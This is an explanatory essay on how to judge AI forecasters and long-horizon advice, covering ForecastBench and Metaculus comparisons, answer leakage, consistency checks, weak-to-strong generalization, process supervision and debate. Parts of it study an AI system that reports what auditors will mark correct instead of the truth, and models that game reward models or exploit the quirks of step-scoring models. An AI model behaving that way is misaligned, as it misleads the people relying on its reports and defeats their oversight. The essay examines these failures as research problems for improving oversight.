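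By July 2026, the gap between AI systems and superforecasters had nearly closed. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the leading system, Cassi AI's, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters overall and ranked above them on market questions. The p-value for the overall difference was 0.41, which means that two equally accurate forecasters would produce a gap at least that large 41% of the time. This result doesn't establish that the system and the superforecasters are equally accurate.

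The bigger weakness is that the superforecasters last took part in 2024. They and the newer AI systems answered different questions, so the institute adjusts the scores for difficulty, but it admits that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although teams do better, and hardly updated their forecasts. The institute plans a new round with human forecasters for autumn 2026.

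Metaculus avoids this problem by giving people and AI systems the same questions at the same time. From January to April 2026, ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the 297 scored questions in a tournament for 173 bots, which could not see the professionals' answers. Metaculus compared the professionals' combined forecast with that of the ten best bots, which it had picked using the other questions. For a yes/no question, the score is

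100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / professionals' probability for what happened).

The bots averaged −20 in the second quarter of 2025, which is equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 65% when the professionals gave it 80%. In spring 2026 they averaged −1.25 (95% confidence interval −4.9 to 2.4), equivalent to about 79% on the same question. However, nine of the ten professionals each beat every bot.

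On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, who forecast things like the price of Brent crude and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, estimates that he spent under 150 hours on it. The people who enter the cup are not necessarily the best in the world, and when many bots compete, the winner has probably also been lucky. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company calls AI successes in earlier tournaments "exhibition results", but also thinks the machines are now close to human performance.

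These results are good evidence that the best AI systems forecast about as well as very good people over weeks and months, but they provide almost no evidence about forecasts over years. The cup covers four months. ForecastBench includes forecasts up to ten years ahead, but it began in 2024, so the earliest three-year forecasts can be checked in 2027 and the earliest ten-year ones in 2034.

### Leaked answers and copied prices

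Developers who don't want to wait can run a backtest, in which an AI system forecasts events that have already happened. This gives hundreds of results in a day, but the answers can leak. The system may have read about the event in training, or its search engine may return an article updated after the event.

Metaculus reviewed several claims that AI had matched the best human forecasters and found that most came from backtests. In one, an AI system scored 0.0934 on 177 questions and the human crowd scored 0.0952, where lower is better. However, the AI's score included a statistical correction that was not applied to the crowd's, and without it the AI scored 0.0999. Another researcher reported that the result did not hold on a different set of questions. Telling a model to ignore what it knows does not fix backtests, since a study of models told to pretend ignorance found a 52% gap in Brier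 scores.

A small leak of answers is enough to spoil a close comparison. In the most careful of these studies, a system called AIA Forecaster scored 0.108 and superforecasters scored 0.111 (lower is better). If the two were equally good, the system could have gained that lead by seeing the answers to only about 3% of the questions and getting those perfectly right. Its developers found leaks in 1.65% of search results, and one question can draw on many results. Their live test against market prices avoided leaks but had only 64 questions.

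Live tests have a different flaw, because a system can copy the market. When ForecastBench's organisers showed GPT-4.5 the market's probabilities, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them, and 26 of the 122 matched exactly. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, compared ForecastBench's entrants with the prices they had received. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did worse than the price, and none did significantly better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Copying is sensible when a question has a market, but it doesn't help with questions that have none, like the one about colds in 2040.

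Defenders of the AI systems can reply that the superforecasters did not clearly beat the market price either. In July 2026, 17 AI entries also ranked above the superforecasters in the early results on dataset questions, where there is no crowd forecast to copy. Good Judgment objects that long data series and clear past frequencies suit machines. That is true, but the AI systems' skill on such questions is still real.

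### Forecasts up to 25 years ahead

Tetlock had also asked some of his forecasters a few longer-range questions, and the last of the 25-year forecasts reached their deadline in 2022. In 1988 he asked 13 people how likely each of 21 countries and other groups was to declare itself a nuclear power, and prove it with a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he asked 34 people the same question about a similar list, and added 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions break away. He chose subjects that change slowly but do change, and left out very unlikely candidates such as Iceland.

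Tetlock and colleagues counted people as specialists on a subject if they worked or had published on it. They had 4 specialists on nuclear weapons in 1988 and 11 in 1997, as well as 9 specialists on borders.

| | Nuclear weapons | Borders and secession |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 42 | 40 |
| Changes within 25 years | 5 | 9 |
| Specialists' average Brier score | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Other forecasters' average Brier score | 0.057 | 0.092 |
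| Specialists' forecasts above 50% that proved wrong | 23% | 24% |
| Other forecasters' forecasts above 50% that proved wrong | 45% | 27% |

The nuclear specialists were better than other forecasters at identifying which countries would go on to test weapons, and they raised fewer false alarms. Over 10 and 25 years, they also comfortably beat a rule that gave every country the true average probability, which nobody could have known in advance. The border specialists had no advantage over other forecasters. As forecasts looked further ahead, errors grew about 2.5 times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons.

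This is some of the only systematic evidence of skill at forecasting so far ahead, but it is thin. The five nuclear changes in the table come from three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea, because two of those countries appeared in both years' lists. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country. They could beat the average probability by knowing little more than that Pakistan was a more likely candidate than Sweden, so the comparison with other educated forecasters is more informative.

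Sceptics say that such results depend on luck, since history could easily have gone differently. To test this, the researchers rescored the forecasts as if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons, and the specialists' lead grew slightly. Their advantage in forecasting nuclear war was more fragile. They had given it a 5% chance within ten years, against 13% from the others, and so scored better when it did not happen. Had it happened by 2007, the specialists would have scored worse than the others, at 0.85 against 0.73 (lower is better).

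Nobody has done a similar study of AI systems. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks people still forecast better than AI over periods of years, but competent AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have tested this. Old predictions by other people are little help. Open Philanthropy points out that many were too vague to score, and that the records needed to score others no longer exist.

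### Looking for contradictions

If nobody can check an answer, people may still be able to check whether it is consistent with other answers. FutureSearch's system gave a 7% chance that respiratory infections would halve by 2040. To be consistent, it must also give at least a 7% chance that they will fall by at least a quarter by then, because infections cannot halve without falling by that much. If it gives 5%, people can tell in 2026 that at least one of the two forecasts is wrong.

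Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this idea into a general method. The tester identifies how the true answers to related questions must constrain each other, then searches for cases where the system's answers violate that constraint.

The researchers first tested Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess engine. When a player has only one legal move, the positions before and after it must have the same value. They compared the engine's evaluations of the two positions in 400,000 such cases, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The evaluations differed by more than 0.05 in 6.3% of cases, and by more than 0.25 in 0.05%, or about 200 cases. In another test, the engine recommended a rook move for Black and estimated Black's winning chances at 68%. After the move, its estimate fell to zero because the move let White force checkmate.

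The other examples come from language models that are now several generations old. GPT-4 forecast sports records for successive years, and some of its forecasts got worse, which is impossible because a record changes only when somebody beats it. GPT-3.5-turbo made bail decisions from descriptions of defendants, and was sometimes more likely to grant bail when the researchers added crimes to the defendant's history. The researchers could detect these errors without knowing the future records or the right bail decisions.

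A forecaster can pass every such consistency test and still be badly wrong. Suppose one thinks a treaty has a 1% chance of collapsing each year. The probability of a collapse within T years is then 1 − 0.99^T, which gives 5% within five years, 10% within ten and 26% within thirty. The forecaster also gives the treaty a 74% chance of surviving thirty years, so the forecasts are all consistent. But if the true risk is 10% a year, the chance of a collapse within thirty years is 96%, and the expected Brier score of the thirty-year forecast is 0.53. A second forecaster gives a 60% chance of collapse within ten years and 55% within thirty, which is contradictory because a treaty that collapses within ten years has also collapsed within thirty. Yet the second forecaster's expected score for thirty years is better, at 0.21.

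Consistency is still somewhat related to accuracy. Suppose someone gives rain an 80% chance and dry weather a 60% chance. Lowering both by 20 percentage points makes them add up to 100% and reduces the sum of the two squared errors either way, from 0.40 to 0.32 if it rains and from 0.80 to 0.72 if it stays dry. But the correction can worsen the one forecast that somebody cares about. If it rains, the squared error of the rain forecast alone rises from 0.04 to 0.16.

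Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, measured the connection between consistency and accuracy in AI forecasters. They generated related questions for each of 1,587 ForecastBench questions and tried several ways of reconciling the answers from a forecaster built on GPT-5.1. One kind of contradiction they counted was giving an event a higher probability than a broader event that includes it.

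| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in contradictions of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained to reconcile the forecasts, using the reasons behind them | −9.3% | −83% |
| Average of ten forecasts for each question | −6.6% | −53% |
| Move the numbers to the nearest consistent set | −2.8% | −100% |
| Language model without the special training | +4.0% | −100% |

The last method removed every contradiction but made the forecasts less accurate, while the trained model left some contradictions in place and improved accuracy the most. When the researchers withheld the forecaster's reasons from the trained model, its gain fell from 9.3% to 2.7%. This suggests that much of the benefit came from noticing evidence that the forecaster had used for one question and overlooked for another.

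Defenders of consistency checks therefore have a good reply to the treaty example. Fluri and colleagues treat a failed check as proof of error, available before any outcome is known, but do not treat a pass as proof of accuracy. People have reason not to rely on a system that fails often. Consistency also ties distant forecasts to near ones. If ten similar treaties each had a 1% annual risk of collapse, people would expect perhaps one collapse at most in five years, compared with about four if the risk were 10%. A forecaster who has to stay consistent could not explain away four collapses and keep the old thirty-year forecast. This assumes that the treaties are alike and their risks stay roughly constant, which would have to be justified from knowledge of treaties.

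### Predicting what other forecasters will say

Reciprocal scoring replaces the missing result with other people's judgment. The organisers divide forecasters into two groups and reward each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. They can calculate the scores the same day, even for a question about 2100.

The argument for this method is that people who cannot talk to the other group must guess its answer. If they expect its members to be competent and to try just as hard, the obvious guess is the answer the evidence best supports. Careless answers lose money, so people have a reason to work carefully.

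The method can reward a wrong answer when both groups share a mistake. Suppose the evidence on colds supports a 30% chance, but nearly everyone has read the same pessimistic report and answers 7%. One member has good reason to think 30% is right. If she answers 30%, her squared error against the other group's median is 0.23², or about 0.05. If she answers 7%, her error is zero, so she scores better by hiding what she knows.

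A defender can answer that she should publish her reason, so that both groups change their forecasts. That helps if the organisers let people exchange arguments before they answer and if the others can recognise a good argument. It also helps to choose groups that rely on different sources, since agreement between them is then more informative, just as agreement between climate models is less informative when they share code. Such groups may be hard to find among AI forecasters. When Metaculus surveyed the makers of bots in its spring tournament, the ten best-placed respondents outside Metaculus all used GPT-5.2 or a later version in the series, and nine used GPT-5.4. Two groups of such bots could agree because they are largely the same system.

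Metaculus also has direct evidence that closeness to a crowd's forecasts can be a poor target. It used an automatic search to improve GPT-4.1's instructions, judging each version by how close its forecasts came to those of the platform's users. The winning instructions beat the original ones on that measure, but in a live tournament of about 350 questions they averaged 2.76 points per question, compared with 4.71 for the original ones. Metaculus lists several possible causes, including out-of-date crowd forecasts, but has not tested them.

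ForecastBench uses peers' judgments more cautiously. While a market question is open, it scores each forecast by its squared distance from the crowd's latest probability, then replaces that with a final score when the answer is known. Karger and colleagues defend the interim score because crowd forecasts tend to move closer to the truth as the resolution date approaches. That defence is sound for a question with a month to run, but weaker for one about 2040, because the crowd has not yet seen the years of news that would correct its forecast.

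### Scoring the same forecasters sooner

A third substitute is to ask long-range forecasters related questions that resolve soon. Their accuracy on these questions serves as a surrogate outcome, an early measurement used in place of a later result that matters more.

The Forecasting Research Institute does this with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a recurring survey. In June 2026 it reported that the panel's median expert expected artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people across most intellectual work, in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. Nobody can score that forecast yet. But the February 2026 round also covered when AI would catch up with superforecasters on ForecastBench, as Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* describes, and people can already compare those answers with the results. The institute also made its own estimate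 in October 2025, when it extended the trend in scores and estimated parity in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. AI probably reached parity in July 2026, nine months after that estimate and about four months before its central date, well within the interval.

Quick scores help people choose between long-range forecasts only if the forecasters who do well on shorter-range questions disagree with the others about longer-range ones. In Tetlock's study, the two groups barely disagreed about the long-range risk of nuclear war. The nuclear specialists had the better record over 10 and 25 years, but they put the chance of a nuclear war within 100 years at 40% and the other forecasters put it at 42%, so knowing who had the better record barely changes the 100-year forecast.

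Sometimes short-term results don't show which group of forecasters is better. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists to discuss long-term dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. It later scored them on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did equally well overall, so these scores give no reason to prefer one group's long-range forecasts to the other's.

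The more basic objection is that skill on near questions may not transfer to distant ones. Tetlock and colleagues found that specialists had an edge in short-run forecasts about nuclear weapons but not about borders, and that accuracy over 25 years also held up better on nuclear weapons. This gives some support to the view that skill does transfer, but the evidence is limited because it compares only two subjects.

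AI progress is a harder case. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, that year. These misses seem to suggest that a forecast of 2050 for artificial general intelligence is too late. Some experts reply that the misses may amount to one mistake, since AI abilities tend to rise together, and so are weak evidence about the next 24 years. People and machines also shared this mistake, so reciprocal scoring between them would have rewarded it.

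The institute's researchers are also looking for artificial settings that can supply missing results. Decision-makers usually want to know what would happen if they acted, and about a year ago the institute found that AI systems were significantly worse at these conditional questions than at ordinary ones. In Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations, researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on from that point many times to see what the decision caused. The real world is harder to forecast than the game, but the gap between a system's scores on ordinary and causal questions may be similar in both.

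Alexander's ideal test of long-range forecasting is to remove all knowledge of modern events from an AI system and ask it to forecast what came next. If a developer could train a capable system only on material from before a date such as 1990, researchers could score hundreds of its 25-year forecasts in an afternoon. They would have to keep out every later document, and failures to do this have already spoiled much shorter backtests. The system would also have far less to learn from than a modern one, so a poor score might not mean that the forecasters people use today would also forecast poorly.

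## From quick tasks to slow ones

One way around slow feedback is to train and test a general AI on tasks with quick results, such as solving programming problems or forecasting next month's oil price, and then trust it on tasks with slow results or none. This depends on transfer, meaning that ability or reliability carries over from tasks people have scored to tasks they haven't.

The new task may differ from the old one only in taking longer to score. If a system that forecasts oil prices a month ahead starts forecasting them ten years ahead, people can eventually score those forecasts too. But the new task may be one that nobody can ever score, such as judging whether a law made a country fairer. A system could succeed at the ten-year forecasts and still judge the law poorly.

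### What trial and error can reach

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) uses the example of trying to get Bob to vote for Alice. One method is to try many ways of persuading him and see which ones work. Another is to build a model that predicts Bob's behaviour and search for whatever would lead him to vote for her. Both methods suit any goal that people can easily measure over a short time.

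Now suppose they want to help Bob work out whether voting for Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants. Trial and error cannot do this, because no quick result shows whether Bob decided well. Christiano argues that they have to understand what they are doing and why it should turn out well. Data still helps, but they need that understanding to know what to learn from it.

In Christiano's other examples, reducing reported crime is easier to measure than preventing crime, and reducing someone's feeling of uncertainty is easier to measure than increasing their knowledge. Institutions already tend to favour the more measurable goal in each pair. He expects machine learning to widen the gap, because it can search through enormous numbers of strategies for the one that scores best.

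### The exchange between Ngo and Christiano

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, criticised this scenario in a post, and the two men debated it in the comments. Ngo agreed that developers train AI systems by trial and error, but he thought this would be very hard on real tasks whose results take a long time to arrive. He therefore expected developers to teach systems to reason well on quick tasks and then have them apply that reasoning to slow ones. People new to a field can learn from spoken instructions what matters there, including things that are hard to measure. Ngo saw little reason why an AI system with a detailed understanding of the world would be drawn to measurable goals instead.

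Christiano accepted part of this. He thought a system that predicts well 1, 10 and 100 minutes ahead might well do so 1,000 minutes ahead, though he called the question wide open. He could imagine many systems successfully extending their predictions from 100 days to 10,000 days (about 27 years). But he did not think this would show that a system could go from predicting what can be measured to predicting what can't. For example, a system might learn to predict how many crimes police will record in 2050 but be no help in predicting how many will occur.

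Ngo doubted that most skills learned on short tasks would carry over to long ones, because the task itself changes with the time allowed. Adding to someone's knowledge over ten minutes means telling them things, while over a year it might mean doing original research. He allowed that prediction might be an exception. He expected a general motivation to follow instructions to carry over, which a system could learn from many short tasks and then apply to long ones.

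Christiano answered that the same training could equally teach a system to do whatever the person giving the instructions would rate highly. Ngo thought this less natural, because early in training a system is bad at fooling people and may have no concept of reward, so what people want would be simpler for it to learn. Christiano thought existing models were already responding to quirks in how people labelled and evaluated their work.

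They also disagreed about how much later checks would help. Ngo distinguished feedback that is easy enough to collect for training from the more laborious checks people can make once a system is in use. Thousands of researchers might spend years studying a powerful system's effects, and a system that had never trained on those checks would have had little opportunity to learn how to game them.

Christiano expected the two kinds of feedback to end up close together, since developers would design their training to do well on the later checks. For instance, he thought they could realistically collect 10,000 historical examples of one-year plans. He also saw both kinds as human estimates of how well the system is doing, whereas people can barely define what they really want. Suppose that developers train on people's verdicts after a week and check verdicts after a year, but what matters is the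 verdict after a century. Even then, Christiano saw a significant chance of getting a system that works for a year but not indefinitely.

Christiano and Ngo were both unsure. Depending on which side he was arguing, Christiano put the chance of good generalisation, if people really try for it, at no less than 25% or 50%, or at no more than 50% or 75%. Ngo ended up more sympathetic to the argument than when he started, but had no strong opinion about which motivation a system would learn.

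### Two systems with the same record

A good track record on quick tasks cannot show whether an AI system reports the truth or just what its auditors will accept. In a simple example, a city asks two systems 299 questions that its auditors will check within a year, such as whether contractors will finish a bridge by June. The first system reports what is true, as far as it can tell. The second reports whatever the auditors will mark as correct. The auditors make no mistakes on these questions, so the two systems give identical answers, and all 299 are right. For each system, this record rules out a failure rate above 1% on questions of this kind, with 95% confidence.

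The city then asks whether a new policing programme would reduce burglary. There are 2,000 burglaries a year, of which victims report 1,000. The programme would make reporting so tedious that victims would report only 800, but the number of burglaries would stay the same. The first system answers no. The second answers yes because anyone who checked would look at the police figures, even though nobody plans to check.

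Suppose that city officials have bought one of these systems but don't know which. By Bayes' rule,

odds after the record = odds before × (chance of this record from the first system / chance of this record from the second).

Both systems were certain to produce this record, so the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. Officials who started out thinking they were three times as likely to have the truthful system as the other one should still think so after 299 questions, or after 299,000. If they scored the burglary question against the police figures, the truthful system would look worse.

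The second system doesn't have to intend to deceive anyone. Training that rewards correct marks gives both systems the same reward, so something other than the score determines which one the developers get.

### Objections to Christiano's scenario

Ngo also doubted that pursuing measurable goals would do the damage Christiano feared. He argued that organisations that focus on a single metric often lose to those that don't, because success also depends on things the metric leaves out. For example, a firm that maximises revenue growth is more likely to go bankrupt than one that aims for sustainable growth. He added that people usually restrict technologies that do serious harm, and that governments already regulate finance, health care and education to prevent much smaller dangers.

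Another critic recalled the mathematician George Dantzig, who in the late 1940s invented an efficient method for solving a large class of optimisation problems. Dantzig used it to plan his diet and told his wife to feed him whatever the computer recommended. The first diet included 500 gallons of vinegar. When he removed vinegar from the list, the next included 200 bouillon cubes a day, and after several more attempts he went back to a common-sense diet. The critic used the story to argue that people quickly notice when a powerful method gives them what they asked for instead of what they wanted.

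That works when the mistake is obvious, as the 500 gallons of vinegar were. If the diet had been slightly short of some vitamin, Dantzig might have eaten it for years. A commenter added that early algorithms only made recommendations, which people could ignore, while newer systems may act before anyone checks.

In the comments on his post, Christiano said he thought the most likely outcome was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. In the failures he had in mind, the results of AI systems' work look acceptable on video even after things have gone wrong. Carl Shulman, another researcher, replied that this situation would not last. People with fairly trustworthy AI would use it to build more trustworthy AI and reverse most of the damage, while people who had lost that ability would soon lose control altogether. The first half of Shulman's reply assumes that people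 can tell which of two systems is more trustworthy, something the city officials could not do.

### Weak supervisors and strong students

Researchers have tried to measure transfer directly. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied what happens when a supervisor knows less than the system it trains. They used a small language model in place of the human supervisor.

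They first trained the small model on correct answers, then had it label new examples, mistakes included. They trained a much larger model on those labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to see how well it could do with a perfect supervisor. Their measure is

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor gets 60% right, the student 75% and the perfectly supervised copy 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the copy. A student that gave the same answers as its supervisor would also get 60% and recover none of the gap.

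The students almost always beat their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. With the smallest supervisor, the largest student recovered only about 25%, but nearly 80% when the researchers also rewarded it for being confident in its own answers. Burns and colleagues think the larger model had already learned much of what it needed in its earlier training, so the weak labels only had to indicate which task to do.

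Results were worse on the other two tasks. On chess puzzles, students of the weakest supervisors recovered almost nothing, though they did better when the researchers used models of intermediate size as steps between supervisor and student. Students did worst at predicting which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer, usually recovering about 10%. That task is the closest of the three to judging open-ended advice.

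The researchers also looked for the failure in the city example, where a system learns to say what its supervisor would say. Students did copy some of their supervisors' errors, but larger students copied fewer. This is encouraging, but Burns and colleagues warn that it may not hold for future systems. Their students had no special practice at imitating small language models, but future systems that learn from human writing will probably be very good at predicting what people think.

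*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a theoretical paper, reaches a similar conclusion about the limits. The bounds it derives on the student's errors depend mainly on how accurate and well calibrated the supervisor is, and on whether training stops before the student fits the supervisor's mistakes.

### From easy questions to hard ones

A supervisor might instead give correct answers to easy questions and none to hard ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested this with school science questions, university science questions, trivia and arithmetic problems. They compared three versions of a model on the hard questions: one that had learned from easy examples, one that had learned from hard examples, and one given no examples. The easy examples usually gave 70% to 100% of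 the improvement that the hard ones gave. Easy examples could even work better, because they cost less to label and people make fewer mistakes labeling them.

These percentages measure the improvement from training, not the trained model's reliability. If a model gets 50% of hard questions right with no examples, 60% with hard examples and 58% with easy ones, the easy examples provide 80% of the improvement that the hard ones do, but the model still gets 42% of the questions wrong.

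Later work was less optimistic. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) reports that a mathematical model did best when it trained on problems of every difficulty, and that performance suffered in both directions, from easy to hard and from hard to easy. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, then measured difficulty much more finely. They collected the results of thousands of language models on six sets of questions and gave each question a difficulty β and each model an ability θ, so that

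chance of a correct answer = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − β))).

This is the same kind of curve that Elo ratings use, with a question in place of an opponent. The researchers sorted each set into ten levels of difficulty, trained models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Transfer was best between neighbouring levels and weakened as the levels got further apart. When the gap was large enough, training sometimes made a model worse than it was before.

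Hase and colleagues also saw signs of a decline at large distances, so the two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Part of the remaining difference may come from the models. Hase and colleagues mainly used one that had not been trained to follow instructions, so a few easy examples could teach it the question-and-answer format. Kordi and colleagues used models that could already handle this format and had less to gain from easy examples.

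Kordi and colleagues also found that human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, were mostly poor guides to how difficult questions were for the models. Someone who relies on transfer from quick tasks to slow ones therefore has trouble judging how much harder the slow tasks are for the system. A question about a thirty-year plan may look to a person like a slightly longer version of questions the system has answered well, but be much harder for the system.

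### From checkable tasks to open-ended ones

Developers now do much of their training by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer and the model learns from the result. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that this suits mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check correctness, but that subjective tasks still need human feedback. For subjective tasks, developers usually train a reward model to predict how much people would like an answer. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) cites earlier findings that a model can learn to score highly on a reward model while doing badly on tasks with checkable answers.

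In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of whether training on one kind of task helps with the other. They trained copies of a small language model with the same method on 5,000 prompts each, changing only the prompts and the source of the reward. To test conversation, they had another language model choose between two answers and counted how often it chose their model's.

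| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, checked by a program | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics, scored by a reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Questions from many fields, checked against answers | 77.6% | 84.2% | 35.1% | 65.9% |
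| Questions from many fields, scored by a reward model | 78.6% | 78.0% | 47.8% | 73.7% |
| Open-ended requests, scored by a reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Yin and colleagues emphasise that training on checked answers left performance in conversation far behind. More such training didn't help, since a model another team trained on 46 times as many checkable questions scored only 30.3% and 65.0% on the two conversation tests. But the table also gives Ngo some support, because training on mathematics alone produced 45% of the best run's improvement on one conversation test and 71% on the other. Some of that improvement may come from the model, which started with no such training, learning to give a proper answer at all.

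Transfer in the other direction was stronger. The model trained on open-ended requests improved at mathematics almost as much as the model trained on mathematics, even though it was never shown a correct answer. The researchers suggest that the reward model had learned, to some extent, what correct reasoning looks like. In these short runs, training for higher scores from the reward model therefore also made answers more accurate, at least where someone could check them.

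The conversation scores are weaker evidence. The judge was a language model choosing the answer it preferred, and nobody tested whether following the advice would have turned out well. A reward model trained on human preferences also had an advantage from the start, because what it learned is close to what such a judge measures. In Christiano's terms, these tests can show that a model has become better at convincing Bob, but not at helping him decide.

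### Who holds the answers

Researchers need correct answers to measure whether a system succeeds on hard tasks. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that nobody will have them for tasks that people cannot evaluate. They still used correct answers to measure their results and consulted them many times while improving their methods, although they held out their largest model and about half of the language tasks. Their student models also did better when training stopped at the right moment, but finding the best moment required correct answers. Hase and colleagues used university questions that were hard for the model but had answers in the dataset. Yin and colleagues had no correct answers for conversation, so they used another model's evaluations.

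These experiments are therefore evidence about transfer to tasks that people can score. Applying them to tasks that nobody can score means assuming that transfer works the same way there, which is the point in dispute.

For tasks that are merely slow, developers can assume less by moving in steps. They could train a system on results that arrive within a day and test it on results that take a month. If that works, they could train it on the month-long results and test it on results that take thirty times longer, about two and a half years. The next step of the same size would require results that take about 74 years. Each step is also only one test of whether training transfers to results that take that much longer, however many questions it includes, because one system's answers are not independent.

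Unmeasurable tasks need a different test, in which the usual way of scoring gives the wrong answer and the testers know it. The city could survey burglary victims in one district, keep the survey secret, and ask both systems about that district. The truthful system would match the survey, and the other would match the police figures. (Debate between AI systems aims at something similar, by helping people notice mistakes they would otherwise miss.)

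Christiano could object that a system might pass the checks by learning to predict both surveys and police figures, and still mislead people where neither exists. Ngo would reply that the more the later checks differ from training, the fewer wrong motivations can satisfy both. That is a good reason to vary the checks and keep them out of training, but we still wouldn't know how often the system fails on questions that no check covers.

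## Judging the reasoning when the result cannot be seen

If nobody will learn for thirty years whether an AI system's advice was right, people can still examine how the system reached it. They can check each step, ask a second AI system to argue against the conclusion, or read the reasoning the system wrote down as it worked. Researchers have tried all three, mostly on questions whose answers they already knew.

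### Checking each step

Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) makes the case for checking steps. Ought, a research organisation that was building an AI research assistant, distinguishes two ways to train a system. Developers can supervise outcomes by adjusting the whole system towards whatever produces better final results. Or they can supervise the process by breaking a task into steps that people understand and judging each one. For example, an AI business adviser could learn from the profits its decisions earned, or from a supervisor's verdict on each decision, given before anyone knew the result.

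Ought's main example is a literature review on whether iron supplements would help someone. The reviewer clarifies the question, searches for papers and checks whether each one studied similar people, was a randomised trial and has a low risk of bias. The reviewer then discards the papers that fail and summarises the rest. A person can judge each step in minutes, even if the supplements take years to show an effect. Ought argues that this approach could work for tasks with no outcome data, such as predicting the long-term consequences of vaccines, and that it gives a system no outcome measure to game.

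Ought also points out that engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying them. But engineers can test parts on the ground and get results quickly. As with climate projections, they had quick evidence for the parts and used theory to predict how the parts would work together. Supervising the process is more convincing when people have already tested steps of the same kind.

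Ought admits that developers will be tempted to go back to training whole systems on their final results, because this almost always improves the score on any one measure. But the separate steps gradually stop meaning anything on their own. A commenter on Ought's post suggested that people might do better to spend their limited time specifying the desired outcome more carefully. That may be right for many tasks, but it doesn't help much when the outcome won't be known for decades.

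To apply this idea in training, developers use a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defines the score as

pₜ = PRM([q, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁], xₜ),

where q is the question, xₜ is the current step and pₜ is the estimated probability that this step is correct, given the steps before it. An outcome reward model instead gives one probability that the final answer is correct. Long arguments need very reliable steps. If each step has a 95% chance of being right and errors are independent, a ten-step argument has a 60% chance of containing no error, and a thirty-step argument has a 21% chance.

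*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) describes the best-known early experiment. Researchers at OpenAI generated up to 200 solutions to each of many mathematics problems and trained reward models to judge them. The reward models were trained on the same solutions, but one kind learned from a verdict on every step, another from a verdict on the whole solution, and a third from a check of the final answer. A larger model gave the first two kinds of verdict in place of people. Learning from verdicts on every step worked best at every amount of training data. Checking only the final answer rewards solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

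According to *TextualVerifier* (2025), process reward models reached 78.2% on MATH, a set of competition problems. Researchers could calculate that score only because every problem in the set has a known answer.

Later work has extended the method to science, medicine and, in *BioPRM* (2026), laboratory protocols in biology. But *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that process reward models typically fail on mathematics problems harder than those in the standard sets. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a system trained to score well with such a model can exploit the model's quirks without reasoning any better.

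Someone also has to know which steps are good. Human labels are expensive, and *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that when an AI agent acts in the world, people often can't tell whether a single action was correct. Developers then estimate whether it was from the eventual outcome. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards a model only for predicting whether whole solutions are correct, which also makes it better at checking individual steps. This is useful in mathematics, but it doesn't help with policy advice, where the outcomes are missing.

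### A debate about a treaty

A judge who cannot find an argument's flaw may still recognise it when someone points it out. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems through debate. Two systems argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker AI system decides which is right. The proposal depends on the hypothesis that a lie is harder to defend than to expose.

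Debate also has a mathematical basis, which *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can do only quick calculations can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists believe this class includes many problems that the judge could not solve alone. In practice, debaters play imperfectly and judges make mistakes.

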